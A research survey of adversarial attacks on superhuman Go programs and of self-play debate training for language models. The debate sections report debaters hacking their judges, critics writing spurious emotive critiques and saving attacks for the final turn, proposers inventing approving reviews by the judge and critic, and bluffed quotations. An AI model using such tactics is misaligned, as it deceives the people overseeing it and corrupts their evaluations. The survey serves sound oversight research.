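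KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won when the bot started with nine free stones.

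### Defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the defended program, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still with a cyclic attack.

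*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence with more training, along with two others. One was iterated adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to beat the current adversary, a new adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget ordinary Go. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence.

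| Defended program | New adversary | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
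| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 visits | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% as much compute as training its victim. Both the gift attack and the cyclic attack on the same network worked less well against versions with more search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

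The nine rounds of training resemble alternating best responses, except that KataGo's training data still included games from earlier rounds. With at least 16 visits per move, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so the training didn't cycle. But the next adversary usually found another way to win. A developer who looked only at results against past opponents would have thought KataGo was nearly safe. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

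The separately trained adversary showed that it was not, even though it had never played the versions of KataGo from the earlier rounds and used less than 5% as much compute as the final version. The rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, this adversary still won only 4% of games after long training, while the original adversary had won nearly every game against the original KataGo at that level.

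Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks caused the weakness. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans when given 32,768 visits. It also lost to a cyclic attack, and at 512 visits it even lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. They therefore suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because a player that only meets copies of itself may have little reason to explore. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that a deeper transformer or another design might do better.

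Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. KataGo's developer said in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* that the attacks on the nine-round program and the transformer both still targeted cyclic groups. The variations look almost the same to a person, and one simple defence works against all of them. KataGo had learned to handle the examples in its training without learning the general idea behind them.

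### Training against a population of adversaries

Tseng and colleagues suggested that PSRO, or a method like R-NaD, might find such attacks during training and remove the weakness. Nobody appears to have published a test of this in Go. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested a simpler population method in two small games. They trained one main player against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against the frozen main player and training the main player against all the opponents. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main player, so the method took n + 1 times as many training steps as training one player.

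The first game was the laser-tag game that Lanctot and colleagues used, made zero-sum by taking a point from the tagged player. Self-play players trained for 25 million steps, and new adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat them. Adversaries needed almost twice as many steps to beat a player trained with 80 opponents. That is a modest gain for 81 times the compute, and adversaries that kept training still won eventually. Some self-play players were also hard to exploit from the start. On average, adversaries attacking self-play players got worse with long training, while those attacking population-trained players kept improving.

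In the second game, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Training against two opponents was enough to make the uninformed player much harder to exploit, and adding more made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave think the number needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows rather than how many situations it contains. If so, a developer could not work out how large a population to train from the size of the game alone.

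This game also shows that messages between players can make a policy exploitable. Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful adversary until they let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on the score. The best policy would ignore the opponent's symbols, but adversaries learned to use them to confuse their victims when 50 symbols were available, though not when there were fewer than 25.

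### Stronger players since 2024

More recent work has made self-play stronger with less compute, but has not measured how the resulting policies perform against a worst-case opponent. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search and easily defeated the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of enemy pieces. Ataraxos needed far less compute and data than earlier attempts. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used ordinary policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four GPUs. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

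Such results are consistent with Rudolph and colleagues' case for simple methods, but they measure strength against people who had not trained for millions of games to beat one program. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained adversaries against it.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies a different danger, an adversary that can remove some of a player's legal moves. Agents trained by self-play in small poker games, including those trained by neural fictitious self-play, did badly when the adversary chose which moves to remove. In the largest poker game, the adversary did 4.8 times as much damage as random removal, and further training did not help the agents recover. A debating opponent cannot remove moves, so the result is only weak evidence about exploitability in the usual sense.

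### Why the two cases differ

Rudolph and colleagues asked which training method gives the least exploitable policy for a fixed budget. Self-play can do best on that measure and still produce an exploitable policy. Wang and colleagues asked whether one very strong program had a weakness that an adversary could find. Differences between the games also contribute to the contrast in results.

The first difference is size. A computer can check every situation in liar's dice with two dice each, but Go has around 10^172 positions. Training can visit only a tiny fraction of them, and how a network plays in the rest depends on how well it generalises. An exact calculation of exploitability includes every mistake, even in situations that never came up in training. Because a trained adversary may miss some mistakes, a failed attack in Go would not have shown that KataGo was safe.

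The second is how rarely the losing positions occur in self-play. Suppose that a dangerous ring of stones comes up in one self-play game in 100,000, and that KataGo always misjudges it. Learning to judge it correctly would change the result of at most one game in 100,000, so ordinary training barely rewards it. But an adversary that can steer every game towards such a ring will win nearly every time. More self-play mostly improves average strength, so a program can become far better than any human and still lose to a poor player.

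KataGo kept losing to new versions of the attack after training on many examples, though, so rarity does not fully explain the weakness. It is unclear whether a penalty like the one in magnetic mirror descent would have helped. The penalty prevents cycling and keeps unlikely moves in play, which matters a great deal in games that require randomness. But a cyclic attack takes a long series of unusual moves, and slightly more random play would rarely produce the whole series. Debate may combine both difficulties, since a good debater may have to randomize its strategy and an opponent can choose from a vast number of arguments.

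## Reading-comprehension debaters trained by self-play

Unlike in Go, where the rules determine the winner, a judge decides who wins a debate. Training can therefore make debaters win more often without making the verdicts more accurate. The first researchers to train language-model debaters by self-play measured both the debaters' win rates and the judge's accuracy. They used reading comprehension, where the right answers are known and the text can be kept from the judge.

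### Anthropic's attempt in 2023

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 model on QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers. Two copies of the debater each argued for a different answer in a single speech, without seeing the other's speech. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, read both speeches but not the passage. A program marked which quotations came from the passage, to show the judge which to trust.

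Each debater's reward was the judge's log-odds for its answer. If the judge gave answer A an 80% probability, the debater defending A received ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and its opponent received −1.39. Meanwhile, the judge trained on the correct answers.

On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%. The gain came from training the judge, since each version of the judge was tested on the same range of debaters. Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones, but a given judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters.

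Self-play training strengthens the case for the wrong answer as well as the right one, so accuracy rises only if the right answer benefits more. Radhakrishnan thought that current models were probably too weak for this to show. Early runs, in which the judge was not yet being trained, also showed signs of judge hacking. The debaters learned phrasing that the judge rewarded. For example, they would admit that the right answer might look correct at first glance, then argue for the wrong one.

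### The NYU experiment

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) of New York University found the relationship that Radhakrishnan had looked for. They used the harder part of QuALITY. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge again saw only the passages the debaters quoted.

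Each debate had two turns. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's. They then read both openings and wrote their second speeches at the same time. The judge read all four speeches, chose a winner and gave its confidence.

The debaters were copies of a long-context version of Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,574 speeches from earlier experiments. GPT-4-Turbo had written about four fifths of the speeches, and people had written the rest. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without that training, it was overconfident and sided with a model arguing alone 72% of the time, although such models defended the right answer only half the time. The judge stayed frozen while the debaters trained. It was far more capable than the debaters, whose only advantage was access to the story.

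### From debates to preference pairs

To find out which speeches persuade the judge, Arnesen and colleagues had one debater write two versions of each speech, while its opponent, a copy of the same model, wrote only one. The two openings started two debates, and each split again in the second turn, making four complete debates. A second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. An opening's score was the average over the two debates that contained it.

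For example, suppose the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the debates that follow the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in those that follow the second. The openings score 0.7 and 0.4. The two openings form one pair of speeches to learn from, and the two second speeches after each opening form two more. The scores are noisy because each opening has only two continuations.

Doing this for both sides of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs. No correct answers entered the scores, which came entirely from the judge.

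### The modified DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The standard version records only which response is better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use how much better it is. For two speeches y₀ and y₁ written in response to the same prompt x, their loss is

L = H(P, P_θ) + λ · (fine-tuning loss on the better speech)

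P = σ(γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁))

P_θ = σ(β [log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

Here r is a speech's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. P is how strongly the model should prefer y₀, given the two scores. P_θ is the preference implied by how much each speech's probability has changed between π_ref, the model before DPO, and π_θ, the model being trained. The cross-entropy H is lowest when P_θ matches P.

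The constant γ, set to 7 for debate, controls how much a difference in scores matters. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model has to move to express a given preference. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on the higher-scoring speech, with a weight λ of 0.005. Without it, the model could satisfy the first term while making both speeches less probable. (The paper prints this term with a sign that would have the opposite effect, but describes its purpose as raising the better speech's probability.)

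If one speech scores 0.2 more than the other, the target preference is σ(1.4), or 0.80. The first term is then lowest when training has multiplied the ratio of the better speech's probability to the other's by about 16. For a difference of 0.02, the factor is only 1.3. Standard DPO would keep increasing the ratio without limit in both cases.

This resembles the magnet in magnetic mirror descent. If the model met every target exactly and the fine-tuning term were absent, each speech's probability would be proportional to

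π_ref(y|x) · e^(14 r(y))

That is the best response under a KL penalty of strength 1/14 (about 0.07), with the reference model as the magnet. But the scores r come from stored debates against particular opponents, so this is a penalised best response to those opponents, not an equilibrium.

Using the size of the difference helped. After one iteration of training, a model that used the logarithm of the judge's confidence as the score beat a standard DPO model in 67% of debates, and one that used the log-odds beat it in 71%. Both narrowly lost to a model that used the confidence itself, which became the final choice.

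### Between self-play and fictitious play

Arnesen and colleagues ran two iterations. In the first, the fine-tuned model debated a copy of itself. In the second, the model from the first iteration did the same, producing another 7,512 pairs. They then pooled both sets of pairs and trained again from the fine-tuned model. All the checkpoints in their results come from this last run.

Like fictitious play, pooling gives both generations of opponents equal weight, but each speech has a score only against the version of the model that was debating when the speech was written. A reply that worked against a weak opening from the first generation may not work against a stronger one from the second. Also unlike fictitious play, the method outputs the latest model rather than a mixture.

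The procedure is therefore closer to two steps of self-play with a memory. The final model never debated itself during training, so the data doesn't penalise weaknesses that appeared only in the last run. Two iterations are also too few to show whether training would cycle, since even the toy debate needs four changes of strategy to return to where it started.

### Did better debaters make the judge more accurate?

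On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the pre-DPO debaters. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million. A 4-point gain could not produce so small a p-value with one debate per question, so the test presumably pools repeated debates or several checkpoints, which makes it less informative about how the gain would carry over to new questions.

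They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Consultancy is a simplified stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, where nobody argues the other side. They trained a consultant the same way as the debaters and tested it in three formats. The table gives the judge's average accuracy across checkpoints. Questions count as easy if the debater, before DPO, chose the correct answer when allowed to pick a side. It chose correctly 66% of the time.

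| Format | What the judge reads | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, written without sight of each other | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, with a chance to reply | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

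Double consultancy closes 7 points of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore comes from letting the judge compare two cases. The remaining 2 points come almost entirely from the hard questions.

Training the consultant made it more persuasive, raising the share of verdicts in its favour from 36% to about half, but did not make the judge more accurate in any of the three formats. After DPO, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the latter change was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first.

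Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to please one particular judge. They had GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge, assess the same checkpoints. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that some of what the consultant learned worked mainly on the judge it trained against. The debater result is encouraging, although both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses.

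### What the win rates measure

Arnesen and colleagues measured the debaters' skill with a round-robin tournament between checkpoints. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend. A checkpoint won if the judge's average confidence in it over the two debates was above 50%. They then fitted Elo ratings to the results and converted each rating into a probability of beating an average checkpoint. That probability rose from 31% before DPO to 67% at the end of training.

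Elo assumes that a single number per player explains all the results, and that assumption fits well here. The initial and final models' ratings imply win rates of 31% and 67% against an average opponent. From these ratings, the final model should beat the initial one about 82% of the time, and it actually won 82.5% of the time.

That doesn't show that the final model is close to equilibrium. A rock-paper-scissors player could gradually shift from always playing Rock to always playing Paper. Every checkpoint would beat all the earlier ones on average, and a single ranking would explain every result. But the last checkpoint would lose every game to Scissors, which no checkpoint ever played. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* points out that a player that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the observed players only partly reveal.

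The initial model's losses in the tournament put a lower bound on its exploitability, as KataGo's losses did. Here the bound is 0.325. There is no such figure for the final model because nobody trained an opponent to beat it. The reward during self-play can't provide one either, since two copies of the same model always win half their debates on average.

### Rebuttal, hidden text and assigned sides

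Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that debaters exposed each other's errors, which is how Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work. Their debaters wrote what looked like rebuttals, but the judge was just as accurate in single-turn debates, where nobody could reply. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) likewise found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to judges of code and logic problems. They tested models without debate training, so rebuttals might still be useful during training.

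The single-turn experiment suggests that having an opponent in training matters. With one turn each, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and only the models' training differs. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, although the difference from the last consultancy checkpoint was not significant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debaters have less to gain from unsupported claims because these are less convincing beside well-evidenced ones.

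The gain is harder to interpret because the judge can't read the story. Almost any relevant quotation helps such a judge, and the trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words. Some of the 4-point gain may therefore come from showing the judge more of the story, not from helping the judge to reason. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in earlier QuALITY experiments shrank when judges could see the passage. The gain may not carry over to an overseer checking a long proof, who already has the whole text and needs help finding the flaw.

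Assigning sides is a more fundamental limitation, because half the time the training rewards a model for making the wrong answer convincing, and it never rewards the model for choosing the right one. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael acknowledged that the experiments had made the supervisor more accurate, but that the aim is to train models that are more accurate themselves.

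Assigned sides may also make consultancy an unfairly weak baseline. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant choose its answer and rewarding it for being convincing. If the truth is usually easier to defend, the consultant should learn to choose it. He estimated a 70% chance that this would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY. One debate researcher replied that the even split between right and wrong answers was deliberate, because it starts every method at 50% accuracy, so any improvement must come from the arguments. Another commenter objected that without an opponent, a false answer may be just as easy to defend as a true one. A debater can also choose its answer, as the proposer does in Kenton and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments.

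## Proposer and critic trained together by reinforcement learning

In 2026, two teams used the proposer-critic game on competition mathematics to train debaters that choose their own answers. Wells and colleagues used small open-weight models, and Kenton and colleagues used larger proprietary ones at Google DeepMind. In both experiments, the same model was trained in both roles, and a frozen language model judged. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to reward the debaters. Proposers became more accurate in both experiments, but the judge's verdicts became much less reliable in Wells and colleagues' experiment and stayed about as reliable in Kenton and colleagues'.

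### An open-weight experiment with a small judge

Wells and colleagues used copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as debaters and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the main judge. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems.

They tested two forms of debate. The two-turn form ends after the critique, while the four-turn form adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a final statement by the critic. Both players can reason privately before their first turn. Each piece of writing, private or visible, could be at most 768 tokens, or roughly 575 words.

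Wells and colleagues used two single-player methods for comparison. In consultancy, the proposer argues alone, as in the New York University experiment, but picks its own answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no judge and rewards the proposer for matching the known answer. They expected consultancy to perform worst and RLVR to perform best.

With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose under all four methods, and both forms of debate finished between the floor and the ceiling. When a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B judged instead, the four methods gave similar results. That judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could help it little.

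The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The methods' ranking is therefore only weak evidence that the critic helped.

### Separate averages for the two roles

Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates per question. To decide which responses to reinforce, Wells and colleagues calculated an advantage for each one, separately for each role:

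advantage = reward − average reward of that role in the eight debates on the question

Using a separate average for each role matters when one role usually wins. If the critic's average reward is 0.9 and the proposer's is 0.1, then relative to the joint average of 0.5, a typical critique has an advantage of 0.4 and a typical solution has an advantage of −0.4. Training would raise the probability of typical critiques and lower that of typical solutions, including good ones. These effects cancel out over enough samples, but in a single batch they can outweigh the differences between good and bad responses.

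*SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models by self-play on simple games and uses a similar correction called role-conditioned advantage estimation. Two roles can have different expected rewards even when the same policy plays both, for example because one player moves first.

Separate averages leave another source of noise. The eight critics in a group respond to eight different solutions, so a critic that happens to get a wrong one may earn a high reward without arguing well.

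### Accuracy rose while the judge got worse

In the four-turn debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whatever its merits. Wells and colleagues call this a spurious-critique strategy. In four-turn debates, the critic also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

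The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, which the reward structure can explain. If the judge accepts correct solutions with probability a and incorrect ones with probability b, being correct raises the proposer's expected reward by a − b. A critic that makes the judge harsher towards all solutions lowers both probabilities, but subtracting the average reward removes the drop they share.

For example, suppose that 80% of solutions are correct, and that the judge's acceptance rate falls from 0.9 to 0.4 for correct solutions (a) and from 0.5 to 0.1 for incorrect ones (b). The share of correct verdicts drops from 82% to 50%, but the extra reward for being correct, a − b, only shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3. The proposer loses most of its debates but still has a substantial incentive to solve the problem. That incentive disappears only if the judge accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often,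 and it reverses if the critic's attacks succeed more often against correct ones.

### DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues used harder questions, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debater's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it. Averaging eight verdicts per debate made the rewards less noisy.

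Training used a scheme called prefix-then-diverge. For each question, the trainer picks one turn of the debate at random. The model writes everything before that turn once, writes several versions of the chosen turn, and then completes the debate for each version. Only the versions of the chosen turn affect the weights. If that turn is the critique, all the versions respond to the same solution, so none has the advantage of an easier solution to criticize.

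The players also had to learn slowly, at a quarter of the single-player baseline's learning rate, because faster updates could make two-player training unstable. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. For both reasons, debate took longer to reach its peak than the baseline, in which the judge assessed the proposer alone.

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
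|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone, scored by the judge | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Proposer and critic, scored by the judge | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy mostly holds |
| Proposer alone, scored against known answers (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate scored 74.7, closing about 45% of the gap between the baseline (72.6) and RLVR (77.3). The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this figure is too high, because the calculation treats several solutions to one problem as independent evidence. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the RLVR score comes from one run.

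They consider the behaviour after the peak more important because a developer would use a judge only when the right answers are unknown, and so could not see accuracy start to fall. Stopping the baseline's training at the wrong time would lose a lot of accuracy, whereas stopping debate training late would lose little.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

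MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP count the correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A useless judge can still be right most of the time. If 75% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 98% of all answers, whether or not they are correct, it is right 74% of the time but has an MCC of 0.

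The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate. The baseline proposer's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, so it was hacking the judge.

### What the players learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write as if others had already approved its work. About 90% of its solutions included commentary impersonating the judge or the absent critic by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's visible assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

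In one sample problem, nine letters arrive during the day in numerical order, and a secretary types them from the top of a pile. The eighth has been typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter always arrives after lunch and is typed first, which gives 128. But that letter may already have been typed, or it may be typed between any two of the others, so the right answer is 704. The proposer's solution also included an invented approving review by the critic and an invented explanation by the judge. The real judge then repeated the proposer's argument and accepted it.

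With a critic present, the proposer still took shortcuts, but the impersonation and most of the other tricks did not develop. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out steps the proposer had actually skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

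Two sample debates show this critic raising a valid objection and an invalid one. In the first, the proposer minimised an expression by assuming that a variable could reach a lower bound. The critic pointed out that no positive real numbers achieve that bound, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. In the second, the proposer correctly solved a logarithm problem. The critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. The researchers chose both debates as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each kind of objection occurs.

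Judge hacking may be easy to learn because the same trick works on many questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, RLVR's results on new problems declined much more than the baseline's ability to persuade the judge. They suggest that a judge's errors vary less from question to question than the mathematics does. Training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool might therefore be enough for a model to learn to fool it on others.

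Two attempts to prevent this without a critic failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### How to read the cross-play results

A flat win rate can mean that the proposer and critic are improving at the same pace or that both have stopped learning. To tell these cases apart, Kenton and colleagues used cross-play in a run where critiques were limited to 100 words. They matched each checkpoint against opponents from the same point in training and from 5% of training earlier and later. A heatmap shows the proposer's win rate, with proposer checkpoints as columns and critic checkpoints as rows.

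The following table uses invented numbers to show what steady improvement by both players would look like.

| | Proposer at 20% of training | Proposer at 25% | Proposer at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critic at 20% of training** | 0.60 | 0.65 | not played |
| **Critic at 25%** | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| **Critic at 30%** | not played | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The diagonal shows self-play, where the proposer's win rate seems to stay the same. Later proposers win more often against a fixed critic, as each row shows, and a fixed proposer wins less often against later critics, as each column shows.

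In the real heatmap, win rates rose along the rows until about 40% of the way through training, when the proposer's accuracy also levelled off. Win rates decreased down the columns until roughly 25% of the way through. After those points, neither pattern was consistent, so both players may have stopped improving. The researchers saw no clear cycling.

That conclusion rests on matches between opponents that were never more than 5% of training apart. In a cycle, each player is always adapting to its current opponent, so comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints can suggest steady progress. Suppose the toy debaters circle their equilibrium at a distance of 0.3 and take half the training run to complete a circle. On average, the proposer wins 55% of debates against the current critic and 57% against the critic from 5% earlier. Against a critic from three quarters of a circle earlier, it wins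 only 51%, because it no longer plays the strategy that beat that critic.

The lack of consistent gains after 40% is some evidence against a cycle like this, but a difference of two percentage points would be easy to miss in a heatmap, and a slower cycle would be even harder to see. Matches between distant checkpoints would be a better test. They were for AlphaStar, whose self-play agents lost to some of their own past versions. But such matches would only show how the players do against strategies that training has already produced.

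### Weaker judges and extra turns

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debate. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the full-strength judge. The rebuttal made no difference with the full-strength judge, which was already robust to hacking without it.

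In the debates, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had arguments from both sides.

More rounds of debate do not always help. Brown, Kirch and colleagues used self-play debates on multiple-choice questions to train the same Qwen model as Wells and colleagues. They first taught the model to answer every question wrongly, then told it during debate training to keep doing so only on health questions. Proposers recovered their accuracy more slowly when debates had more rounds, especially on the health questions. The researchers attributed most of the lag on those questions to improvements on other questions not carrying over, rather than to successful scheming by the debaters.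 The result may therefore be weak evidence about debaters without such instructions.

### Frozen critics

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues replaced the learning critic with a frozen model. The results were similar to or worse than those of the single-player baseline. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential.

A plausible explanation from game theory is that a frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a fixed scoring system for solutions. The proposer can learn which errors get past both, just as it learns which errors get past a judge alone. A critic that is also learning can respond by looking for those errors.

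The evidence for this conclusion is thin, though, because the paper gives no accuracy figures for these runs and doesn't identify the frozen models. Other researchers also dispute whether critics need training at all.

### Why critics needed word limits

A critic in training can learn to exploit the judge's biases. When Kenton and colleagues let critiques be any length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every question, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, they report in a post about the work.

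The collapse fits the earlier calculation. If the judge rejects nearly everything, both a and b are close to zero, so being correct barely raises the proposer's reward. Learning then depends on a few acceptances that may have little to do with the mathematics.

The researchers therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. They stated the limit in the prompt and reduced a player's reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the proposer's solutions or either player's private reasoning. Training went similarly under all three limits, except that at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

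The limits also restrict honest critics. A critic can point out a sign error in a hundred words, but perhaps not explain why a long argument fails at one subtle step. The judge may then accept a flawed solution that a fuller critique would have exposed.

Honest critics had difficulty even when the proposer was frozen. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the known answers. It learned fairly well to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

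The rules of the game may add to the difficulty, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. So even after the critic exposes a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. This removes part of debate's theoretical appeal, which is that checking one disputed step should be easier than solving the whole problem.

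Wells and colleagues suggest other ways to restrain the critic, such as a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Both players could also write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can save an attack until the other can no longer answer. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

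### Why the two experiments turned out differently

| | Open-weight experiment | DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Harder part of MATH, much of which the debater could already solve | Similar to contest problems, with room to improve |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on private reasoning | 768 tokens | None reported |
| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens, or about 575 words | 50, 100 or 150 words |
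| Last word | Critic | Critic, or proposer in debates with a rebuttal |
| Judge during debate training | Increasingly rejected correct solutions | Stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise how easy the questions were for the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them, which left little to learn. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the debater by cutting its reasoning short. If so, part of the improvement in accuracy may come from learning to reason within 768 tokens rather than from learning more mathematics. Easy questions could also affect the critic, because when most solutions are correct, it has few real errors to find and can raise its reward mainly by getting correct solutions rejected.

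The word limits are probably at least as important. Wells and colleagues' critic could write about four times as much as the DeepMind critic's loosest limit allowed. The DeepMind critic also dominated the game when it had no limit, so the two critics may have been equally prone to hacking the judge.

Wells and colleagues partly blame the critic speaking last, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment and the judge remained reliable. Speaking last may do more harm in four-turn debates, where the critic can save its attack for the final turn. DeepMind's longer debates ended with the proposer, so the critic could not do this.

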